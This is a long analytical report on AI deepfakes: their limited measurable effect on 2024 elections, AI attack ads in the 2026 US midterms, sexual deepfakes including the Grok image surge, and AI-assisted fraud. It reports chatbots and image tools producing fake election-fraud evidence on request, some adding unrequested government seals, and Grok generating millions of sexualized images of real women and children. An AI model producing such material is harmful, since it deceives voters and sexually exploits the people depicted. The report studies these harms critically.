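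Indonesia's election is an example of how AI might influence voters without deceiving them. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of serious human rights abuses, ran for president in February 2024 with a cuddly cartoon version of himself as his emblem. His campaign also had an app that let people make AI pictures of themselves with him (Fortune, 2024). A count of deceptive fakes would leave out this material, since voters could tell that the cartoon wasn't a real picture of him.

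Prabowo Subianto won Indonesia's presidential election with almost 59% of the vote. He had lost the previous two elections, before his campaign used AI-generated cartoons of him, but in 2024 he also had a new running mate, the eldest son of the popular outgoing president, Joko Widodo. The cartoons may have made Prabowo seem more likable to people too young to remember his military career, but they are unlikely to have decided the result when the margin was so large. An illustrator could also have drawn them without AI.

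### Romania's annulled election

On December 6, 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, two days before the runoff. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, had come first with about 23% of the vote. The court's reasons included undeclared campaign funding and the covert use of digital technologies and AI.

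The ruling mentioned AI, but the intelligence documents that the government released two days earlier mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts, paid influencers and cyberattacks, rather than deepfakes that had fooled voters. Georgescu had reported no campaign spending. Romanian journalists later reported that the tax authority had found that payments from a mainstream rival party funded one of the TikTok campaigns that helped him. TikTok's recommender system probably spread the videos much further, but that would make this a case of covert promotion and ranking, which can spread real videos as easily as fake ones.

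Georgescu's support also had causes outside TikTok, including anger at the parties that had governed Romania for decades. When the country reran the first round in May 2025 without him, another far-right candidate, George Simion, won about 41% of the vote before losing the runoff. Wierson and others had predicted that AI would upset an election in 2024, and Romania did annul one that year, but the available evidence doesn't show that deepfakes were the cause.

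### Supply, demand and distribution

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that forecasters concentrated on the supply of misinformation, which AI increases, and neglected the demand for it. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, even if the material is poorly made. People who think Harris is unfit for office will share a crudely slowed video of her, but her admirers will distrust even a perfect fake. If demand is already satisfied, extra fakes mostly compete with older ones for the same people's attention.

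Distribution is a separate obstacle. Suppose a group spends $1,000 making a video and $100,000 advertising it to voters. If AI cuts the production cost to $1, the total falls by only about 1%. A fake that spreads by itself needs no advertising, but few posts of any kind spread that way. Simon and Altay add that viewers judge a video partly by its source. A shaky phone recording from the BBC convinces more people than a sharp video from a stranger, and AI can improve the stranger's picture without improving their reputation.

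Even messages that reach voters rarely change their choices. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and ran nine more of their own. In both sets, the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no effect on turnout or on how favorably people saw the candidates.

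These results make it unlikely that deepfakes swayed large numbers of voters in contests like these. They are less informative about the effect of a shocking fabrication. An ordinary advertisement repeats things voters have heard many times, and the other side answers with its own. If voters believed a fake recording of a candidate plotting fraud, it would give them new information shortly before they voted. Goldstein and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3 showed that people can change their answers a lot after reading one false article about an unfamiliar subject.

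The argument about demand also doesn't apply to every kind of fake. Nobody wants to be told the wrong date for an election, so a false message about how to vote, such as the New Hampshire call, can work only if it deceives people. Such messages have to reach particular voters at the right moment, but they don't have to change anyone's opinions. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may fit best in polarized countries with close races, because voters there already hear plenty from both sides.

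### The cycle of technology panics

Simon and Altay draw on the psychologist Amy Orben to explain why so many people expected a disaster even though the obstacles to persuasion were well known. In 2020, Orben described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". In her account, a new technology alarms the public, and politicians ask scientists whether it is harmful. The scientists start almost from scratch instead of building on research about earlier technologies, so their answers come slowly. By the time good evidence exists, people are worrying about something newer.

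The history of faked pictures fits this pattern. In 1912, after photographers had learned to retouch their work, a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to alter a photograph without the subject's consent, but it died in the Senate. People later had similar fears about Photoshop, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 was an early example of such fears about AI.

Simon and Altay suggest several reasons why alarm about AI spread so easily. Technology companies benefit when people think their products are powerful, even dangerously so. Dramatic claims attract more attention than cautious ones, and politicians want to seem active. Some people also had good reason for alarm. Ressa had watched online propaganda change politics in the Philippines, whose government had repeatedly prosecuted her.

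The cycle helps explain why people worry, but it can't show that a particular worry is wrong. *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy*, an August 2024 opinion article in Just Security, points out that early reassurance can also be wrong. It cites the Pew Research Center's 2004 conclusion that Americans were not using the internet to shut themselves in echo chambers, which it calls "laughably rosy". But later studies of browsing and search mostly support Pew's conclusion, so this is a poor example. The article's better example is that the internet destroyed many local newspapers by taking their advertising. This harm to democracy took years to become obvious and had little to do with whether people believed false stories.

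### What the counts could have missed

A deepfake that nobody recognizes as fake will not appear on any list of deepfakes. Most lists also rely on journalists and fact-checkers, who see little of what people send each other on WhatsApp or Telegram and cover some countries and languages much better than others. In May 2024, Olson (2024) argued in *If AI wrecks democracy, we may never know* that AI might already be disrupting elections without anyone noticing.

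The claim can't be tested when stated that broadly, but a narrower claim, that a fake swayed a large share of voters, can be, because such an effect would probably leave traces. Simon and Altay say that it would have shown up as an unexplained gap between polls and results, even with imperfect data. Romania had such a gap, and investigators quickly found the TikTok campaigns. But polls often miss by two or three percentage points for ordinary reasons, so a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence rules out only strong effects, and that researchers need much better data from the platforms.

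### Whether precautions prevented the harm

The warnings about 2024 may have helped prevent the harm they predicted. That February, according to The New Republic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed an agreement on deceptive election content. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in campaigns, and many of these laws required labels on synthetic media close to an election. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the American candidates. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who helped create the deepfake database, told Tuquero that detection, public awareness and outright bans had all mattered.

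Some of these measures came in time and targeted a specific step toward the harm. The clearest case is the New Hampshire call. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and Kramer soon faced a large fine. Nobody repeated the tactic on a similar scale during the campaign. The penalties may well have deterred imitators, though the call's apparent failure to keep voters at home could also have discouraged them.

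The refusals are weaker evidence, because most people who asked for a picture of Trump probably had no plan to deceive anyone, and those who did could use another program. PolitiFact, the fact-checking site Tuquero wrote for, found that Meta's tool easily made pictures that could support the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio. Schneier and Sanders concluded that the companies' bans on political use did not matter much, because enforcement was ineffective and many campaigns used the tools anyway.

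A comparison between countries suggests that safeguards were not the main reason why the feared surge in deepfakes did not happen. Fortune reported in March 2024 that the European Union's rule on labeling deepfakes would come too late for its June elections, and that most of the world was further behind. Yet researchers also found few deepfakes in Bangladesh and South Africa. The comparison is rough, since global platforms applied some of their policies everywhere and observers in those two countries may have missed more deepfakes.

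### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also do harm by making people doubt what is real. Someone can then dismiss real evidence as an AI fake, and what they gain by doing so is called the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Trump falsely said that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was an AI fabrication. The Atlantic Council (2024) notes that thousands of people had been there and that journalists had taken their own pictures. Trump had earlier made the same claim about a real montage of his own verbal slips.

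Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported that he had posted offensive comments on a pornography forum. He lost the election by about 15 percentage points, though he might have done worse without this excuse. Simon and Altay cite an experiment by Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues as limited evidence that such denials can help politicians. Nobody has shown that blaming AI works better than older excuses, such as claiming that a quotation was taken out of context or that a hacker wrote it.

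It is also unclear whether deepfakes reduced trust more generally. In a small German experiment, people who saw deepfakes then rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the videos were fake. Warnings about deepfakes could also reduce trust. In one American survey, four out of five people said they were worried about AI misinformation in the election. Those who followed more news about AI worried more, though people who were already worried may have sought out such news.

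The 2024 forecasts mostly overlooked this kind of harm, which is hard to measure because trust in institutions and news media had long been declining. The evidence shows that politicians tried to exploit doubt about AI, but not that voters became less willing to believe real evidence.

### Close races

*AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* (Hetzner, April 2024) pointed out that Biden had won the 2020 election by just 44,000 votes in three swing states. If about 22,000 voters in those states, roughly one in 500, had switched from Biden to Trump, Biden would have lost his majority in the Electoral College. Neither the incident lists nor any practical survey could detect such a small effect.

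The 2024 election was less close. Harris would have won with Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which she lost by a total of about 230,000 votes. Deepfakes could have changed the result only if they moved a net total of at least 115,000 voters in those states from her to Trump, or about 0.7% of everyone who voted there. The field experiments on advertising make a shift of that size seem unlikely but do not rule it out.

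The argument from close races is correct, but it applies to almost anything that affects an election. A rainstorm, a local scandal or a well-run canvassing operation could also change the result of a contest that 22,000 people can decide. The argument is a good reason to take small harms seriously, but it doesn't show that we should expect deepfakes in particular to be decisive.

Wierson's forecast that deepfakes would change the outcome of many elections did not hold up. The fakes that researchers found were too few, and mostly reached too few people, to have changed many results around the world, and there is no good evidence that a deepfake changed the result of any election in 2024. Schmidt was right that anyone could now generate false information, although most of what misled voters came from older methods. Hetzner's headline, that deepfakes "could" decide the American election, was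 only a warning. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability, and American campaigns have since used AI much more in their own advertising.

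## AI-generated advertising in the 2026 US midterm elections

American campaigns spent about $50,000 on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 elections, according to a Wesleyan Media Project estimate cited in Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026). They spent about $187 million on them in the midterms of November 3, 2026, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). AI tools had also become much better at imitating real people. The midterms were therefore a second and more demanding test of the 2024 forecasts that deepfakes would change election results.

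### Counting the ads

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a group of political scientists who track American campaign advertising, published its first count of AI ads in May. It updated the figures in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) and again in October, when the count reached 220 (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

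| Date of count, 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million | About 80% | More than 70% |

The researchers searched for ads with AI disclaimers, followed news reports and had staff look for images that seemed AI-generated. The tracking firm AdImpact supplied the spending estimates. The researchers call their totals undercounts because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI use, and many uses leave no visible trace. Michael Franz, a co-director of the project, said they could catch obvious fakes, such as an ad in the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.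 They would miss a campaign that used AI only to write a script or improve a background.

Some of the growth between May and September probably comes from a more thorough search, since the project's staff had just begun checking ads in May. But 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the beginning of April, so campaigns were adopting AI quickly.

The change in method also affects the figures on disclosure. In May the researchers relied mainly on disclaimers and news reports, but by September they were also counting ads their own staff had identified. Staff are most useful for finding ads without a disclaimer, so the rise in the share of such ads from 52% to 69% may overstate how much more secretive campaigns became. Unlabeled ads are still harder to find, though, so their true share is probably higher than any of these figures.

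Deck gives the Republican share of AI ads over the whole campaign as 90%. If Republicans had sponsored 80% of 220 ads by mid-October, reaching 90% would have required another 220 ads in three weeks, all of them Republican. The gap is more likely due to a difference in counting. In September, Republicans sponsored 80% of the ads, Democrats sponsored 11%, and independents and issue groups sponsored the rest. Excluding independents and issue groups raises the Republican share for that month to 88%.

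AI ads were still a small part of political advertising. By May, known AI ads accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that campaigns had spent on races for Congress and governor. Figures from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) indicate that ad spending on Senate races alone totaled about $960 million between September 8 and October 11. Known spending on AI ads in all races rose by about $57 million over roughly the same period, which would be 6% of the Senate total even if all of it had gone to Senate races.

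### The deepfakes of James Talarico

The best-known AI ads attacked James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, who went on to win. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a realistic video in which a fake Talarico recited social media posts the real Talarico had written years earlier. One post called "radicalized white men" the biggest threat to America, according to Semafor's *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash*. The fake Talarico then commented, "So true". A label in the lower corner read "AI-generated", in type that The Express Tribune (2026) described as easy to miss.

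Citizens for Sanity, a Republican group, paid a six-figure sum for a campaign in which a fake Talarico wore a dress and sang a parody of "Favorite Things", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Another ad showed the fake Talarico as a disheveled street preacher who held a sign reading "God is nonbinary" and announced that Jesus was "a radical feminist". PolitiFact counted six such ads over several days.

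These videos are hard to classify as deceptive or harmless. Few viewers would have thought a Senate candidate had stood in the street wearing that sign, but some may have concluded he held extreme views about religion. The Republican committee's video was more realistic, but the words it showed Talarico saying were mostly his own. A viewer could have learned something true about his old posts while wrongly believing he had read them aloud on camera.

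Talarico used the ads against his opponent, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton. Shuham describes a reply ad in which Talarico walked among television sets playing the attacks and denied that he was a Chinese Communist or supported sex-change surgery for children. He said he did not need AI because the facts about Paxton were damaging enough. Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". Democrats elsewhere also avoided AI ads and presented the Republicans' use of them as proof that Republicans did not care about the truth. Even so, Talarico had to spend some of his own advertising repeating and denying the accusations, whether or not anyone believed them.

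Other campaigns did not try to hide that their ads were fake. The Republican Senate committee posted a clip of Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate in North Carolina, with the disclaimer "AI Slop, obviously Roy Cooper has much tinier hands". Some candidates used AI to flatter themselves. In California, Spencer Pratt appeared as Batman while running for mayor of Los Angeles, and Steve Hilton appeared as a gladiator while running for governor (Amos, *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, 2026). The Wesleyan totals include joke ads like these, so they do not measure how many ads deceived anyone.

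Foreign governments also came under suspicion. In addition to the Iranian operation with invented journalists, there were deepfakes of celebrities that members of Congress blamed on Russia. Even if Russia made the videos, that would not show how many voters saw or believed them.

### Whether the ads changed votes

After the election, NPR reported that AI ads had not swayed voters, but neither the results nor the spending totals can establish that. Talarico's victory shows only that the ads did not make him lose. If he would have won by 5 percentage points without them and instead won by 3, the ads had a large effect that is not visible in the final result.

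The defeats of candidates who used AI are no more informative. Candidates who are behind may be more willing to try something strange, in which case those who use AI ads would often lose even if the ads helped. A candidate heading for a 10-point loss could gain 2 points from AI ads and still lose by 8.

The same reasoning applies when the target of an AI ad loses. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky lost his Republican primary in May after opponents used AI in ads against him, and he later said that one ad "was actually very effective on the boomers", according to The Fulcrum. But Donald Trump had endorsed Massie's challenger, and the two sides and their supporters spent $33 million on advertising in the district. Massie could not have separated the effect of one ad from the effects of the endorsement and the other advertising, and having lost, he had reason to blame a fake ad.

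A good test would assign similar voters at random to see an AI ad, a conventional ad with the same message, or neither. The gap between the first group and the third would measure the effect of advertising, and the gap between the first and the second would measure what AI added. Such a test would have to be very large. By the rule of thumb for two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point in a close race requires about

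16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01² = 40,000 voters per group.

Smaller studies can measure whether people believe an ad, which is easier to detect than a change in their vote. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes swayed opinions as effectively as real media and seemed at least as credible. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an earlier study that compared deepfakes with other kinds of false reports. The two findings are compatible because false articles can also mislead people, so a good deepfake may be as convincing as a real video without being more deceptive than a false article.

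Experiments on disclaimers suggest that AI can also hurt the candidate who uses it. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Scott Brennen explained that he and other researchers added AI labels to political ads before the 2024 election and found that viewers thought less of candidates whose ads carried one. Viewers gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not necessarily to those from the opposing party, perhaps because they already disliked them. The effects were small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label.

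The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants ran a similar experiment, putting AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos. People who saw a disclaimer trusted the video less and were less receptive to its message, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, which suggests that an AI attack ad on Talarico could have made voters more skeptical of its claims.

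This backlash depends on viewers knowing that an ad is AI-made, but more than 70% of the AI ads counted by October had no disclaimer. Rogelberg also reports this figure in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The experimental results give campaigns a reason to omit the disclaimer wherever the law allows. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Ridout and Franz attribute the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

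None of these experiments measured how people voted in 2026. Together with earlier field experiments, which found that ordinary campaign advertising had small effects, they make it unlikely that AI ads moved a large share of voters. The results are consistent with NPR's conclusion, but also with a shift of about a point in some races.

### Chatbots and fake evidence of fraud

Chatbots could also mislead voters. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested how popular chatbots responded to false claims about elections. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, such as claims that voting machines were rigged or that officials had added fake ballots after the polls closed.

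Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that he had expected bad results and feared a large increase in false information, because chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them. Instead, every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning. They often praised the user's patriotism before explaining why the claim was false. Norden thinks this may persuade suspicious people better than contempt does. The claims were mostly old ones that journalists and officials had already debunked at length, so the chatbots might do worse with a new rumor on election night.

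The details were much less reliable. A third of the responses had a factual error, a third had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these faults, so about one in six had both. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

Chatbots did better on practical questions, such as when and where to vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton found about 92% to 95% of their answers accurate, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. It also cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one practical question, and 5% to 8% of the answers had been wrong, about one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer, with no deepfake involved. Most of these errors probably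 did not stop anyone from voting.

The Brennan Center also asked AI tools for fake evidence of election fraud, such as pictures of discarded ballots. Every image tool it tested produced at least some deceptive material, often with details that made it more convincing, such as unrequested government seals. A couple of years earlier, garbled text would have given away many such images, but Norden said the text was now highly convincing.

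In October, shortly before the election, the center repeated the test on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real safety improvements. The tests are strong evidence that anyone could make such images, but because researchers made the images themselves, the tests don't show how many people did the same to deceive voters.

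### Doubts about real footage

Voters who asked a chatbot whether a picture was fake would often have received a wrong answer. Ahmed reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) that most of the chatbots could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves. Some described fake pictures as photographs of real events and credited them to real people.

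A California law that took effect on August 2, 2026, requires AI companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools generate. But it does not require labels that other companies' tools can read, so one company's chatbot may not recognize that an image from another company's tool is AI-generated. Ahmed found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) that most chatbots were not checking for the labels in October.

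Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts feared voters would both fall for fakes and begin to doubt real footage, which would increase the liar's dividend. In survey data that Bode and Groome describe, election officials' main worries about AI were inaccurate election content and a loss of public trust in the voting system.

The consultants' experiment offers some support for the fear that AI ads will make people distrust real footage. Viewers became more suspicious of videos that carried an AI disclaimer, and some of those videos were real. But the researchers had in effect told viewers that the footage was fake, so it is still unknown whether ordinary exposure to AI ads has the same effect. To test that, researchers would need to show people unlabeled real footage and compare the reactions of those who had seen many AI ads with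 those who had seen few.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Use changed more than the other three links. Even if the Wesleyan researchers missed most AI ads in both elections, better detection could not explain a rise from $50,000 to $187 million. The users were mainly American candidates, party committees and political groups, and many of them had no interest in hiding their use of AI.

Reach also changed, because campaigns paid to distribute their ads. Most of the 2024 fakes spread only if people chose to share them, but a campaign that buys television time can show its ad to people who never asked to see it. By October, campaigns had spent an average of about $620,000 on each known AI ad, which fits the argument that distribution is the expensive part. A spokeswoman for the Republican Senate committee told Semafor that AI could save "thousands of dollars" and days of work, but a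 saving of $10,000 would be less than 2% of that average.

AI tools also improved, though less decisively. People could already clone voices and make convincing pictures in 2024, but by 2026 they could put a lifelike candidate into a whole scene. Safeguards on image generators had not kept up.

The forecast that AI fakes would become a normal part of campaigning came true two years late, mostly as paid attack ads and jokes. There is still no good evidence that such fakes have changed an election result. It is too early to say whether they moved enough votes to decide a race in 2026, because researchers would first need to compare voters who saw the ads with similar voters who did not.

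## Sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud, 2017 to 2026

Outside politics, the harm from deepfakes has been much easier to document. The word comes from a Reddit user, "deepfakes", who opened a forum in November 2017 for putting the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, *The State of Deepfakes*, 2019). Reddit removed the forum three months later. So when researchers published detailed predictions about deepfakes in 2018, sexual abuse was already happening, while election deepfakes were still mostly hypothetical.

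### Two sets of predictions from 2018

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. It covered only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. One of the researchers' main concerns was spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors a deceptive message to one person. Criminals had to choose between sending a million generic messages that fooled almost nobody and spending hours researching a few people to write each of them a convincing one. Software that did the research and writing would remove this trade-off, and criminals would no longer need to speak the victim's language. The researchers also expected criminals to imitate people's voices and "perhaps eventually" pose as someone else in a video chat.

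These predictions were more specific than OpenAI's warning about phishing a year later. But the researchers' five-year limit applied to the technologies they considered, not to when the harm would occur. They also said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts.

In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) predicted that most victims of fake sex videos would be women, that blackmailers would use fakes to extort money or real nude images, and that victims could lose job opportunities. The 2019 version added that criminals could use fake recordings to convince families that someone had been kidnapped. It also said that well-timed election fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", which cannot be proven wrong because it sets no deadline.

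### How much attention each harm received

The table of contents in Chesney and Citron's 2018 draft has two headings for harm to individuals and organizations and nine for harm to society. These counts are a crude measure of emphasis, since the draft discusses sexual exploitation at length. Brundage and colleagues included fake videos of national leaders in their list of scenarios but left out sexual deepfakes, although Reddit closed its deepfakes forum in the same month that their report appeared.

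Gosse and Burkell found that news articles described four problems with deepfakes: they were too easy to make and spread, created false beliefs, undermined politics, and put people in sexual images without consent. The articles emphasized some of these problems more than others. Henry Ajder, who led the 2019 count of deepfakes, complained to Tech Times (2019) that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" and that many people were forgetting pornography. By his account, fraud was getting attention before it was common.

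By October 2019, California had passed two laws on deepfakes (Tech Brew, 2019). One let people sue anyone who made pornographic deepfakes of them without consent, and the other banned deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election. Virginia had also extended its ban on nonconsensual pornography to cover deepfakes.

### From celebrities to classmates

Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. Of these, 96% were pornographic. Everyone in the pornographic videos they analyzed was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. The four largest sites devoted to deepfake pornography had about 134 million views in total.

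The count covered public websites, so it would have missed fakes sent to classmates or used to threaten a former partner. It therefore probably overstated the share of victims who were famous. Chesney and Citron had already quoted a man who said he had made a fake sex video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photos from her social media accounts.

By June 2019, an app called DeepNude needed only one photo of a clothed woman, rather than 380, to make a fake nude in 30 seconds. Its creators withdrew it within days, after a critical news article brought so many visitors that their servers failed. Other people kept distributing copies, and some charged as little as $1 per photo.

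Surveys show that schoolchildren now face this abuse. In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology found that 15% of American high school students knew of a sexual deepfake depicting someone connected with their school. In a survey published in 2025 by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, about one in 17 teenagers said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The first figure is much higher because it counts students who knew of a deepfake rather than victims, and hundreds of students can know of the same one.

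Deepfakes are still a small part of image-based sexual abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) is a survey of several countries in which almost a quarter of respondents reported some form of this abuse. The most common form was a threat to share intimate images, and the least common was the creation of altered ones. Surveys may miss deepfake victims who never learn that the images exist.

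### Three growth rates for the same material

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, has monitored AI-made material since early 2023. Its 2025 figures give very different impressions depending on what it counted.

| What the charity counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made material | 193 | 491 | 154% |
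| Realistic AI-made images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | 14% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | About 26,400% |

*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (The Independent, 2026) gives the figures for reports, and *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) gives the 2025 totals for images and videos. The increase in videos is so large because the charity had found only 13 the year before. If the two years are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586, so the main change was a shift from pictures to video. All these numbers depend on where the charity's analysts looked and what other people reported to them.

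The AI videos were also more extreme. Jacques reports that 65% were in the most severe of British law's three categories for this material, compared with 43% of other videos. Many of the AI videos showed recognizable real children, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 311,610 reports of child sexual abuse material in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. AI-made material appeared in only about 0.16% of them. A small share is much less reassuring here than it was for false claims in the 2024 elections, because a video of a recognizable child harms that child however much other material exists.

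### Grok and the flood of images on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. In late 2025, Grok's public account on X edited photos on request and posted the results. On December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and many users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photos. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

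Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| Group | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

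The estimates are closer than they seem. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, so women in minimal clothing made up about 43% of all the images, almost the same as the newspaper's figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted men and children, and used a broad definition that included swimwear. None of these methods could show whether the person in a picture had agreed to it, so the totals are not counts of victims.

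The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. On January 15, 29% of the 101 images were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Software that could undress people in photos had been available since 2019. Grok made it free and easy to use, and posted the results on a major social network. By comparison, Conger and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. The number of Grok's images fell sharply after January 8, when X limited the feature to paying users. The following week, X said Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing,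 but Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private. The company had caused the surge, but it could still restrict its tool, which DeepNude's creators could not.

### The laws that followed

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime. A 2025 law also made it a crime to create them or ask someone else to, and the government brought that part into force in early 2026, after the Grok images appeared. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

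The American law did not prevent the surge on X, although its criminal penalties had already applied for seven months. Its requirement to remove images had not yet taken effect. The law also defines intimate images narrowly, so many of the bikini pictures probably fell outside it. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Grok kept operating in the United States with limited government intervention. It is too early to say whether the removal requirement has reduced the harm.

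### Phishing and impersonation

Criminals soon began to impersonate people in the way Brundage and colleagues had expected. In March 2019, the head of a British energy company transferred about $243,000 at the request of a caller who sounded like his boss in Germany. The company's insurer said the criminals had used AI to imitate the voice, but nobody published proof.

The best-known case came five years later, in early 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message supposedly from the chief financial officer asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, according to the Hong Kong police. The employee sent the criminals about $25 million in 15 transfers. Brundage and colleagues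 had thought this kind of video impersonation might eventually be possible.

Experiments also support the prediction about spear phishing. Brundage and colleagues cited an early test in which the security firm ZeroFox built a program that tailored tweets to each target's interests, and many people clicked the links. In 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent e-mails to 101 volunteers. Among those who received generic phishing e-mails, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% both for e-mails written by human experts and for e-mails that AI had researched and written without help. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the AI e-mails could be from about 35% to 73%. The experiment is good evidence that AI can beat generic phishing, but it does not establish that AI is as good as an expert.

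Click rates also vary with the message and the audience. When Reuters journalists and Heiding sent chatbot-written phishing e-mails to 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11% clicked. After a click, the criminal still has to obtain a password or a payment.

### What the official loss figures count

2025 was the first year for which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published separate figures on AI. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to PPC Land. That was about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP, an American organization for older people. AARP also describes calls in which criminals clone a voice to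 pose as a relative in distress, much like the fake kidnappings that Chesney and Citron had imagined.

The FBI said these figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, and many never report the crime. Brundage and colleagues had anticipated the first problem, noting that investigators might struggle to distinguish AI attacks from attacks by people or simple automation.

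But the figures may also overstate how much loss AI caused, because a complaint can mention AI even if the scam would have worked without it. For example, the criminal might have used a chatbot only to correct the grammar. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing similar scams with and without it, which can't be done from the complaints.

There is also no earlier AI total to compare with the 2025 figures. Total losses rose 26% that year, but the increase may have had many other causes, so it does not show that AI made fraud more common.

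### Why these harms did not need a mass audience

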